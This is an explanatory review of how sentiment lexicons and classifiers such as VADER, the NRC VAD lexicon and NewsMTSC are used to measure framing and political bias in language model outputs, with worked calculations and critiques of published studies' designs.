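# Sentiment and polarization scores as measures of framing bias in language model outputs

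## Why would the tone of a text reveal its framing?

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is. Researchers compute it from lists of emotional words or with a trained classifier. Many now use it to judge whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, slant their accounts of political issues. Some also use a polarization score, which measures how extreme or how divided a set of outputs is. This slant is called framing bias, and it comes from which aspects of an issue a text selects and the words it uses for them.

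Language models now write many of the news summaries people read, so framing in those summaries is a practical concern. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing in news summaries from 27 models and found that it was often more common than in summaries written by people, with high rates on science and public health. An automatic way to detect framing would be useful, but a sentiment score measures tone, and inferring framing from tone takes several steps of reasoning.

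### What framing is

Most later work starts from the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993). A text frames an issue when it selects some aspects of it and makes them "more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Entman's example is US news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

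A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, American coverage offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably to follow. This frame left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and a reporter could write such a story without using any emotional words.

Other frames do depend on word choice. Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that the cautious program would save 200 for certain, 72 percent chose it, but when they were told that 400 would die under the same program, 22 percent did. Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann (2023), in *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis*, call this equivalence framing, which presents the same information in a different form,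 and distinguish it from emphasis framing, which highlights some aspects of an issue over others. Tone follows the frame closely in the disease experiment, because "saved" is a pleasant word and "die" an unpleasant one, but the framing of the Gulf War coverage may not show up in a tone score at all.

Research on news similarly distinguishes lexical framing, which comes from word choice, from informational framing, which comes from the facts a text includes or leaves out. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected headlines from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets on the same events. After the death of a man who had shot a right-wing demonstrator in Portland, Oregon, a left-leaning outlet wrote "Suspect in killing of right-wing protester fatally shot during arrest", while a right-leaning outlet wrote "Portland's Antifa-supporting gunman appeared to target victim, police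 say". The headlines differ in lexical framing because they use different words for the man ("suspect" or "gunman") and for the person he shot ("protester" or "victim"). They also differ in informational framing, since only the first includes the man's death during his arrest and only the second includes his politics and apparent intent.

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) measured how much bias in news articles is lexical, meaning it comes from word choice, and how much is informational, meaning it comes from the choice of what to report. Annotators marked every biased passage in 300 articles, which covered 100 events as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Of the 1,727 passages, 72.3 percent were informational and 27.7 percent lexical. Almost half of the informational bias was inside quotations, where a journalist can let somebody else supply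 the opinion. The annotators often disagreed before they discussed their markings, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but informational bias was much more common than lexical bias at all three outlets.

Fan and colleagues also tried to find the lexical passages with a polarity lexicon, a list of words scored for how positive or negative they are. It recovered 0.17 percent of what the annotators had marked. The test was small, and pinpointing biased words is harder than telling which of two large collections of text is more negative. Still, the words that annotators find slanted evidently differ from those in a polarity lexicon.

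Some framing changes neither the facts nor the emotional vocabulary. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, took 60 news articles and, keeping the facts fixed, produced versions that differed in evaluative wording, grammatical subject, or the order of information. All three language models tested were best at detecting evaluative wording. The gap is even wider for a score based on word counts, because moving a damaging paragraph from the end of an article to the top doesn't change the score.

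### Tone, target and stance

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word or text is. Arousal is how exciting or calm it is, regardless of whether it is pleasant. "Furious" and "gloomy" are both unpleasant, but only "furious" is high in arousal. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, traces these dimensions to psychology research in the 1950s, when Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words between opposites such as good and bad or active and passive. The good–bad dimension was the most prominent part of a word's connotation. James Russell later found much the same dimensions in emotion words and gave them their present names. Current work such as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) still uses them, together with dominance, the sense of power or control that a word conveys.

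*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions from a large 2013 valence-rating study. Participants read one word at a time and rated how they felt while reading it, on a scale from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), with 5 as neutral. A valence score therefore measures how an average reader feels about a word in isolation, not whether readers consider the word fair.

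Sentiment is the looser term. It usually means the valence of a whole text, but it can also mean someone's attitude or emotional state, in which case it matters whose. Mohammad gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader reporting it, so whoever builds a sentiment tool has to decide in advance whether the sentence counts as negative or neutral.

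The Portland headlines show why overall sentiment can be the wrong thing to measure. The left-leaning headline contains "killing", "fatally" and "shot", so a word list could easily score it as more negative than the other, although it treats the gunman more mildly. Target-level sentiment avoids this problem by measuring what a text expresses toward one named person, group or thing. It is harder to measure in news than in product reviews. Hamborg, Donnay and Gipp (2021), in *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles*, found that journalists mostly convey sentiment by describing what the target did. In one of the paper's examples, the Trump administration "worked tirelessly to impede a transition to a green economy". Annotators marked the sentence as negative toward the administration, even though "tirelessly" is normally a compliment, and the researchers note that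 a reader who cares most about economic growth might take it as praise.

Stance is whether a text is for or against a stated target, whatever its emotional tone. "Without this vaccine, thousands of children would choke to death" is negative in tone but supports the vaccine. A text with a positive tone can also oppose a target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) quotes the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", which praises Bush and from which readers can infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump, whom it never mentions. A model that argues for a policy by listing the disasters it would prevent will therefore get a negative tone score. A later section covers how often tone and stance differ in practice.

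### From words to framing in four steps

Studies that use tone to measure framing differ in their tools, but they share one line of inference:

1. Collect a set of outputs from each model, topic or stance under comparison.
2. Score the words in each output, or the output as a whole, for tone.
3. Average the scores within each set.
4. Read a difference between the averages as a difference in framing.

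We can reasonably expect tone to reveal framing because frames convey moral judgements, among other things, and people usually express such judgements in positive or negative words. Lee and colleagues concluded from their headlines that lexical and informational framing both tend to shift a text's polarity. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) found that each type of frame had its own characteristic sentiment, and that these pairings stayed quite stable over 18 years.

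The method is also convenient. Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gathered 14,000 outputs from each of eleven models, far more than a team could annotate by hand, as Fan's annotators did with 300 articles. A word list takes almost no computing power and returns the same number for the same text every time. Anyone who doubts a score can look up which words produced it. Lee and colleagues preferred word lists to neural classifiers partly for this reason, and partly because a list can give "dead" and "murdered" different scores.

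Each step needs an assumption, however. Collecting outputs assumes that the sample represents what the model would write in ordinary use. Bang and colleagues asked every model for ten news headlines on a topic, which was sensible because headlines carry a lot of framing, but few people ask a chatbot for headlines. The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of invented war scenarios that were identical except that the two countries had swapped roles. They wanted to see whether a model would call the same conduct a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion" by another, and they had another language model score each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment. As a check, they also kept the countries the same and reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. The answers still differed substantially, and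 swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that difference. A study that uses one prompt per topic cannot separate the two effects.

A word often has a different charge in a sentence than it has alone, but scoring assumes the two are the same. Mohammad points out that "hug" means something different when a mother hugs her daughter than when a pipeline hugs the state border. A classifier that reads whole sentences can do better here, but using one assumes that it works as well on the text under study as on the text it was trained on. In tests by Hamborg and colleagues, the best classifier of 2021 reached an average recall (the share of cases it found, averaged over positive, negative and neutral) of 69.8 percent on news, compared with 75.6 to 82.2 percent on tweets and reviews.

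Averaging assumes that the errors cancel out. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain when they do with the example of a person's height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error, and if the errors are random, some too high and some too low, the average of many readings approaches the truth. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, and no number of profiles will average that away. For two models A and B the arithmetic is:

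average score of A − average score of B = (slant of A − slant of B) + (mean error for A − mean error for B)

If the tool's error is the same for both models, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is still valid, even if the tool is rather poor. If the error is larger for one model, the extra error looks exactly like slant. A larger sample does not correct this problem, called differential error, because it only makes the wrong answer more precise.

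An average also gives every scored word the same weight. Entman warned in 1993 against coders who "simply tote up" positive and negative messages, because a charged word in a headline influences readers more than the same word late in the article. Averages can hide framing, too. In the New York Times study, disaster coverage scored close to neutral on average because positive stories offset negative ones.

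Treating a difference in tone as framing assumes that nothing else caused it. Lee's group pointed out that even a neutral report of a terrorist attack will score as negative, so a model that happens to write more about attacks looks more slanted than it is. Many studies give this assumption little attention. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports average polarities of +0.08 for Claude, +0.07 for GPT-4, +0.06 for DeepSeek and +0.03 for Gemini, and takes these directly as evidence of "generally positive framing". *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) defines a change of framing as a change of sentiment between a source text and its summary, which removes the need to infer one from the other. *BIPOLAR* (2025) is more careful. It looks for consistent differences in sentiment between matched statements about different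 parties to a conflict, which at least keeps the subject constant.

### Construct validity

The last step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale gives precise, repeatable numbers that are useless as a measure of height. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

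Validity comes in degrees, and a measure can do well on one aspect of it and badly on another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes several aspects, following Jacobs and Wallach. Convergent validity is how well the score agrees with other measures of the same thing. For framing, the most important of these is the judgement of human readers. Discriminant validity is how well the score avoids measuring other things, such as the subject of the text. Content validity is how fully the score covers the relevant parts of the concept, which is harder for a tone score because so much framing is informational.

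In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) asked annotators to label the sentiment of 1,592 newspaper quotations, and at first the annotators agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60 percent when the researchers told them to label only the sentiment toward the target and ignore whether the news itself was good or bad, and to 81 percent when they also had to set aside background knowledge and interpretation. The researchers made the task reliable by narrowing it. They excluded, among other things, the opinions an author conveys by omitting some facts and stressing others, which they left to research on news bias.

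## How does a word list or a classifier turn a text into a number?

Balahur's annotators agreed more often once the researchers had narrowed the question, and automatic tools narrow it further. A tool that uses a polarity lexicon adds up the ratings people gave to the individual words in a text, and a sentiment classifier estimates which label a human annotator would choose. A 0.3 from one tool has no fixed equivalent in another, even though researchers often put both kinds of score on a scale from −1 to +1.

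### VADER: ratings, rules and a formula

VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) is one of the most widely used lexicon tools. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it for social media posts. They started with more than 9,000 candidates, including words from older lists, slang, emoticons and abbreviations such as LOL. Ten people rated each candidate, without any context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They were asked for the score that "most other people" would choose, because this wording made the ratings more consistent. Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500 candidates, those with a mean rating other than zero and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the raters differed, below 2.5. "Okay" has a score of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

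A standard deviation limit of 2.5 is loose on a scale eight points wide. If five raters gave a word +3 and the other five gave it −1, the mean would be +1 and the standard deviation about 2. The word would enter the list as mildly positive, although half the raters scored it as negative. The lexicon file keeps the standard deviations and the individual ratings, but according to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* the program uses only the mean. Ignoring this disagreement probably matters more for political words, which divide readers, than for words like "good".

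The program then adjusts the word scores for context. To measure how large the adjustments should be, Hutto and Gilbert wrote variants of 30 tweets that differed only in punctuation, capitals or intensifiers such as "extremely", and asked 30 people to rate them. An intensifier changed the average rating by 0.293 and capitals changed it by 0.733, and the program uses both numbers. They report no such measurement for the weights on words before and after "but". The constants below come from Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version of VADER in NLTK, a free Python library for processing language.

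| Context | Adjustment | Score of "good" (1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| "extremely good" | +0.293 | 2.193 |
| "marginally good" | −0.293 | 1.607 |
| "GOOD" in a text not all in capitals | +0.733 | 2.633 |
| "not good" | × −0.74 | −1.406 |
| "good" before "but" | × 0.5 | 0.95 |
| "good" after "but" | × 1.5 | 2.85 |

For negative words, the program reverses the sign of the first three adjustments, so that "extremely horrible" becomes more negative. An intensifier counts slightly less if it is two or three words away from the emotional word. The program also checks the three words before the emotional word for a negation, which Hutto and Gilbert found catches nearly 90 percent of the cases where negation flips the meaning. Finally, each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the text's total 0.292 further from zero.

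If *s* is that total, the compound score, which is the number most studies report, is:

compound = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

The formula keeps every score between −1 and +1. A total of 1 gives 0.25, a total of 5 gives 0.79 and a total of 20 gives 0.98, so the first few emotional words in a text change the score much more than later ones. The constant 15 sets how quickly the score levels off as the total grows.

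In the invented headline "Minister calls roads good but trains horrible", VADER has scores only for "good" and "horrible". The "but" halves the first, from 1.9 to 0.95, and multiplies the second by 1.5, from −2.5 to −3.75. The total is −2.8, and the compound score is −2.8 / √(7.84 + 15) = −0.59. With "and" in place of "but", the compound score would be −0.15. Reversing the order, to "Minister calls trains horrible but roads good", changes it to +0.38. VADER responds to this kind of emphasis only when the writer marks it with "but".

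VADER also reports what share of a text is positive, neutral and negative. In its *Python Code Example*, the sentence "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny." has a compound score of 0.83 but is 75 percent positive and 25 percent neutral. Researchers should specify whether they used the shares or the compound score.

Turning a compound score into a label requires a cut-off, and published cut-offs differ. Hutto and Gilbert counted a text as positive at +0.05 or above and negative at −0.05 or below, while VADER's *About the Scoring* gives +0.5 and −0.5 as typical values. A text whose only emotional word is "good" scores 0.44, which is positive by the first rule and neutral by the second. The percentage of outputs that a study labels "positive" depends heavily on which cut-off it uses.

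Two studies that both use VADER may not run the same calculation. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, applies the word list without the rules for negation and intensifiers (*VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM*). The full program works well on tweets, where its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 raters, about as closely as a single rater's did. It may not work as well on a chatbot's answer about immigration, which is much longer than a tweet and uses few emoticons or capitals to signal its tone.

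### Valence by comparison: the NRC lexicon

VADER's raters had to express feelings as numbers, which people do inconsistently. The same person may rate a word differently on another day, and some people favour one part of the scale. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, avoided these problems by asking people to compare words instead. The resulting NRC (National Research Council Canada) Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon covers 20,007 English terms.

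Mohammad scored words by best-worst scaling, in which an annotator sees four words, such as "banquet", "pencil", "curtain" and "funeral", and picks the most positive and the most negative. Choosing "banquet" and "funeral" ranks five of the six possible pairs, all except "pencil" and "curtain". Each word appeared in eight of the 40,014 sets of four, and at least six people judged each set, so every word was judged at least 48 times. A word's score is the share of judgements in which people picked it as most positive minus the share in which they picked it as most negative. A word picked as most positive 30 times and most negative 3 times out of 48 would score 0.56.

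Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. "Love" and "happy" have a valence of 1.000, while "toxic" has 0.008. The arousal and dominance scores came from separate questions. "Homicide" has an arousal of 0.973 and "siesta" 0.046, while "powerful" has a dominance of 0.991 and "weak" 0.045. Some studies sum the arousal scores to measure how sensational a text is.

To test reliability, Mohammad repeatedly split the judgements at random into two halves and computed the scores from each half separately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 for valence and 0.90 for arousal, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 in the large 2013 study that used a nine-point scale. But across the 13,915 words the two lexicons share, their scores correlate at 0.81 for valence and only 0.62 for arousal. A difference between two language models, especially in arousal, might therefore appear with only one of the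 lists.

*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) expanded the lexicon to 55,001 entries, including about 10,000 phrases. About eight people rated each new entry on a seven-point scale instead of using best-worst scaling, so the list now mixes two methods. The new ratings are also highly reliable by the split-half test. Scores now run from −1 to 1, which moves the midpoint from 0.5 to 0, so anyone comparing results from the two versions has to convert the scores to the same scale first.

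Other lists differ in size and in how they score words. AFINN has about 2,500 words, by Mohammad's count, with whole-number scores from −5 to +5. In the copy that Apache hosts, "abuse" has −3, "accuse" −2 and "accept" +1. SentiWordNet covers 147,306 sets of synonyms, but algorithms rather than people assigned the scores, and Hutto and Gilbert describe it as very noisy. LIWC, a program popular with psychologists, sorts words into categories. The version that Hutto and Gilbert tested had 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. It didn't measure strength, so it would give "The food here is exceptional" the same score as "The food here is okay".

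### Three probabilities from a classifier

Many newer studies use a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Developers take a network already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative. The network splits a text into words or pieces of words, represents each as a list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts each list based on the words around it. "Hug" can therefore have one representation in a sentence about a mother and another in a sentence about a pipeline.

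The last layer produces three raw scores, one for each label, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(label) = e^(raw score of that label) / (sum of e^(raw score) over all three labels)

Raw scores of 1.5 for negative, 1.0 for neutral and −0.5 for positive become probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Researchers commonly reduce these to P(positive) − P(negative), which here is about −0.50.

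Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one loses information. A bland sentence with a 96 percent probability of being neutral and 2 percent for each of the other labels scores 0. A sentence that the classifier finds equally likely to be positive or negative, at 49 percent each, also scores 0, even though it may be full of charged language. The score also reflects how certain the classifier is of the label rather than how strong the feeling is. A classifier can be almost certain that both "The food is good" and "The food is great" are positive and give both a score near 1, whereas VADER gives them different scores.

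Many of these classifiers also accept only about 512 word pieces at a time, so researchers must split a longer answer or cut it short.

### A score for one person

A lexicon or an ordinary classifier gives the sentence "I like Bert, but I hate Robert" a single score, although it expresses opposite feelings about the two men. The example comes from the PyPI page for *NewsSentiment*, a free Python package that classifies sentiment toward one person at a time. The user splits the sentence into the text before the person's name, the name, and the text after it, and the classifier predicts the sentiment toward that person only. A second run with the other name marked gives a separate result for the other man.

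Hamborg and Donnay (2021) created the training data and the classifier in *NewsMTSC*. They collected more than 11,000 examples from US political news, including articles from left-wing and right-wing outlets. Five crowdworkers rated each sentence on a seven-point scale for its author's attitude toward one person. Taking the author's perspective helped the workers set aside their own opinion of a politician. Hamborg and Donnay then reduced the ratings to positive, neutral and negative, and kept an example only if at least four of the five workers agreed.

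In a sample of 50 examples from the finished dataset, 42 percent used quotations to convey a judgement and only 14 percent used loaded language, so the classifier had to learn much more than a list of charged words. It combines a language model with external knowledge sources. On a test set that resembles ordinary news, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 83.1 out of 100, compared with 81.7 for the best earlier model.

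That accuracy applies only to examples that met the agreement rule, and 50.6 percent did. The test therefore left out many sentences that readers understand differently, and disputes about framing are often about such sentences. The dataset also covers only people, so researchers need to check that the classifier works for countries, policies or religious groups before using it to measure sentiment toward them.

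### Why zero is not neutral

People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, even when they are not praising anything, so a neutral text can score above zero. Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood called this the Pollyanna hypothesis in 1969, and later researchers found the same tendency in books, newspapers, song lyrics and tweets.

The tendency toward positive scores comes from how often people use each word, so it can't be seen from a lexicon's entries alone. VADER's list has more negative entries than positive ones, about 4,200 to 3,300 by the count in Socius' *VADER*. *Ousiometrics* (2021) found that valence scores in the 2018 NRC lexicon were well spread across the whole range. But in running text, common words such as "good" appear often, while many of the unpleasant entries are rare. With AFINN, the sentence "The machine accepts coins and has the ability to print tickets" gets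 +1 for "accepts" and +2 for "ability", although it only describes a ticket machine.

A slightly positive average, like those the study of Pakistani languages took as evidence of positive framing, is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, because a plain factual text on the same topics might score just as high.

A normal target-level score can be below zero. In the NewsMTSC test set that resembles ordinary news, 361 mentions of people are positive, 587 neutral and 624 negative. Scoring these as +1, 0 and −1 gives an average of −0.17. A language model that wrote about politicians as these journalists did would therefore seem hostile to anyone who expected an average of zero.

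How a method treats unlisted words can also shift the baseline. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) calculates the valence of a social media post from each word's frequency and NRC score and the post's total word count. The neutral midpoint of the 2018 scale is 0.5. If unlisted words count toward the total but add nothing to the sum, each one has the same effect as a word with the lowest possible valence, and a post full of names and numbers will score as negative.

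### What a long answer does to a few loaded words

A headline may have ten words and a chatbot's answer 400, most of them without any emotional charge. Imagine an answer of 20 sentences and 400 words. Ten of the sentences contain the word "good" once each, and no other word is on VADER's list. A second answer is the same except that "horrible" replaces a neutral word in two of the other sentences. Many readers would notice the change at once, but its effect on the score depends on how the researcher combines the words:

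| Method | First answer | Second answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per word | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Average of the 20 sentences' compound scores | 0.220 | 0.166 | 0.054 |
| One compound score for the whole answer | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.016 |

Averaging by word dilutes the two loaded words among 398 others. One compound score for the whole answer also hides them, because the total is already so high that the curve is nearly flat. Scoring each sentence first preserves more of the difference, but the second answer still looks clearly positive. The first answer scores 0.05, 0.22 or 0.98 depending on the method, so readers cannot compare VADER averages from two studies without knowing how each study divided its texts.

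Scoring a long answer in one piece also causes two errors in the NLTK version of VADER. First, the rule for "but" applies across sentences, so the first "but" in the answer halves the score of every emotional word before it and multiplies the score of every one after it by 1.5. Second, when a word occurs more than once, the program checks the context of its first occurrence every time. If the first "good" in the invented answer follows "not", the program negates all ten, and the answer's score drops from 0.98 to −0.96. Researchers can largely avoid both errors by splitting the answer into sentences before scoring it.

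Mohammad advises against judging a single sentence by its word scores and recommends comparing large amounts of text. Large samples make a small difference easier to detect, but an average that is 0.05 lower can come from slightly lower scores in every answer or from a few harsh passages in some of them. These would affect readers quite differently. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the distribution of scores and read the most extreme passages.

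## What have studies found by comparing tone across models and stances?

Even a well-computed average is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers kept the same. Some studies give every model the same topic and specify nothing else. Others assign a side as well as a topic, change only the person or group in a prompt, or compare summaries with their source texts. The same gap in tone can be good evidence of framing in one design and almost meaningless in another. Many of the models in these studies are now old, so their rankings matter less than what each design could detect.

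### Headlines on a shared topic

Bang and colleagues collected 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics from each of their 11 models. Ten topics were policy disputes, such as immigration and the death penalty, and four were events or conflicts, such as the war in Ukraine. The prompt named only the topic, so the facts, people and tone came from the model.

The researchers scored tone toward particular targets. They used a program that finds names in text to identify the people, places, organisations and laws that each model mentioned most often. A classifier trained on the NewsMTSC data then labelled each mention as positive, neutral or negative.

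Three of the models (Jais, Yi 34B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2) wrote positively about same-sex couples and negatively about bans on same-sex marriage. Both tones express the same stance, but averaging tone over whole headlines would have partly cancelled them out. The tone labels for bans, courts and countries are less certain because NewsMTSC covers only people.

Bang and colleagues also measured stance without using tone. They had each model write headlines for and against a policy, then used a second program to measure how similar in meaning these were to the model's ordinary headlines. For each ordinary headline they found the closest match on each side. The strength of a stance is:

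stance strength = | average similarity to the closest "for" headline − average similarity to the closest "against" headline |

Both sizes of Llama 2 supported same-sex marriage, but the larger one scored 23 percent and the smaller one 3.3 percent. Legalization appeared in 32 percent of the larger model's relevant headlines and 15 percent of the smaller model's. One such headline, "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", is accurate and plainly worded but still reads as good news for supporters. Part of the difference between the two models therefore came from informational framing, meaning the selection of events to report.

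The researchers' third measure, a classifier trained on sentences that experts had marked as biased in their wording, supports this reading. It flagged an average of 4.1 percent of the headlines from Jais, but the rate ranged from 0.5 percent on same-sex marriage to 18.8 percent on the death penalty. Across the models, same-sex marriage had the least biased wording of any topic, so a count of loaded words would not have shown that the three models above clearly favoured one side of it.

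Bang and colleagues report few numbers for tone, presenting most of their results as charts, and they limit their conclusions to headlines. Within that limit the design is sound, because nobody told the models which stance to take on the topic. A difference in tone between two models therefore reflects something about the models, provided that the classifier works equally well on both.

### Headlines for and against

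*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* used much of the same method but changed the prompt. The researchers asked Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4 for headlines in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi on 11 topics, including blasphemy laws, education and press freedom. For each topic and language, every model wrote 1,000 headlines in support and 1,000 in opposition, about 440,000 in all. A classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a network trained on text in 100 languages, labelled the sentiment toward the people and institutions in the headlines. The researchers acknowledge that their sentiment tools had been trained mainly on English.

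The average polarities of +0.03 to +0.08 mentioned earlier come from these headlines. For DeepSeek, the researchers also found a polarity rate of 35 percent for supporting headlines and −26 percent for opposing ones. The rate is presumably the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones, since a plain share can't be negative. They concluded that DeepSeek frames the supporting side more positively.

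But the prompts explicitly asked for a supportive or an opposing tone, so the 61-point gap may show only that DeepSeek followed instructions. Bang and colleagues also told models which stance to take, and the tone of the headlines followed it closely. A model told to support same-sex marriage wrote "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry", and one told to oppose it wrote "Same-Sex Marriage Threatens Traditional Family Values". Any competent writer given those instructions would produce a similar contrast, whatever their own view.

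A model with no political leaning that follows instructions well will have a large gap in tone between praise and criticism. A model that agrees to praise a policy but waters down every criticism of it will have a smaller gap, even though we would have more reason to call it slanted. Using the size of the gap to measure bias can therefore make the less slanted model look more biased.

DeepSeek's two scores, 35 and −26, are also different distances from zero. This would show that it supports things more warmly than it opposes them only if a neutral headline scored exactly zero. Pleasant words are common, so neutral headlines on these topics could plausibly score +4.5, the midpoint of the two scores. Both sides would then be 30.5 points from neutral.

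Even the sign of the difference in tone depends on which side the researchers count as support. For gun control, Bang and colleagues treated "Anti-gun" headlines as supporting and "Pro-gun" headlines as opposing. If they had called the topic gun rights, the labels would have been swapped, and any finding that a model is more positive about supporters would have been reversed.

The problem also affects the averages, because the researchers built a set with equal numbers of supporting and opposing headlines, which will tend to average out near zero. DeepSeek's average polarity of +0.06 is close to +0.045, the average of its two sides, if both figures are on the same scale. A near-zero average in this design is therefore weak evidence that the model is balanced when nobody dictates a side.

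The researchers say they did not explore framing caused by the prompt. They tested five wordings of the prompt for a political questionnaire, a separate part of the study, and found fairly stable answers, but that test didn't cover the headlines. They also calculated a polarization score for each model, which a later section discusses.

Dictated stances are still useful. Bang and colleagues used them as reference points for locating headlines that models wrote without an assigned stance. They would also suit a study of how readily a model argues each side, as long as the researchers compare models on the same instruction and include a prompt with no stance.

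### The same prompt about different people

Another way to avoid dictating a stance is to change only whom the prompt is about. Researchers call this a counterfactual comparison, because it estimates what the model would have written about someone else. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changed details such as a name, country or occupation in a prompt and compared the sentiment of the text that followed. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison of open-ended text to several social domains. Both are now mainly of historical interest, since they tested models that continued a text rather than answering a user, but later studies have kept the design.

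In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) measured sentiment toward politicians and journalists in language models' answers. The 290 public figures included US presidents, senators, Supreme Court justices and leaders of other Western countries. Rozado gave each model 15 prompts per figure, drawn at random from a set of neutral templates such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about" followed by the name, which produced 4,350 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled the sentiment toward the figure in each answer as −1, 0 or +1, and Rozado averaged the labels separately for figures on the left and on the right.

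The 20 conversational models tended to be more positive toward figures left of centre, and their sentiment toward figures on the right varied more. Six base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, leaned the same way but much less. The later training may add the slant, but Rozado warns that base models often write incoherent text, which would make any real difference in their sentiment toward left and right look smaller.

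As a check, Rozado also tested two models deliberately trained on politically skewed text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and their sentiment scores matched their intended leanings. The method can therefore detect a strong slant, but this result doesn't show that a model without any slant would score equally on both groups.

Real people differ in more than their politics. If one politician has a criminal conviction and another has a Nobel Prize, accurate lists of the most important facts about them will differ in tone. Using many names helps only if the figures on the left and right have, on average, equally creditable records, and people disagree about that along party lines. The gap Rozado found could come from loaded words, a one-sided choice of facts, or the facts themselves, and a label of −1, 0 or +1 can't show which. Abboud and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented war scenarios.

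GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the sentiment, may also be politically biased. Rozado checked a different measure, based on the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, against outside ratings of 48 news outlets and found a correlation of 0.80, but reported no comparable check for the sentiment labels. If GPT-4o-mini recognizes praise of one party's politicians more readily than praise of the other's, its errors would add to the gap for every model in the study.

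Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, varied the reader's stated identity instead of the subject. For fresh news items from the BBC and Reuters, they wrote prompts that began with "I am" and one of 42 identities, such as Muslim, veteran or rural American. Each prompt then asked one of seven questions about the item, such as how it affected the user's community or which of its policies would influence the user's life. Each item therefore produced 294 prompts per model. The main results cover 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

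They sorted the identities into six sets, such as religion, race and politics, and scored each answer with VADER's compound score. They measured sentiment disparity mainly by the range of scores within a set and the average distance from the set's mean. Suppose the answers to five political identities scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The range and the mean would both be 0.6, and the average distance from the mean would be 0.16.

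A second score measured how much the content of the answers differed within a set. The two scores behaved differently:

| | Lowest and highest across the six identity sets | Lowest and highest across the seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment disparity | 0.502 to 0.522 | 0.503 to 0.521 |
| Content difference | 0.039 to 0.070 | up to 0.072, for policy questions |

The sentiment disparity was almost the same across the identities and questions tested, while the content difference was nearly twice as large for gender and sexuality as for politics. Haque and colleagues infer that models change what they emphasize more than they change their tone. However, the table shows only that the change in tone depended less on the identities and questions than the change in content did. Because the two scores are on different scales, comparing them doesn't show that tone changed less than content.

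Haque and colleagues call the second score semantic, but they computed it with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to the distinctive ones. An answer that says "veterans" and one that says "Muslims" will differ on this score even if they make the same point. Every prompt also included an instruction to describe the impact in "short, clear, and empathetic terms". This again dictates the tone, and it may have made the answers for different groups sound more alike.

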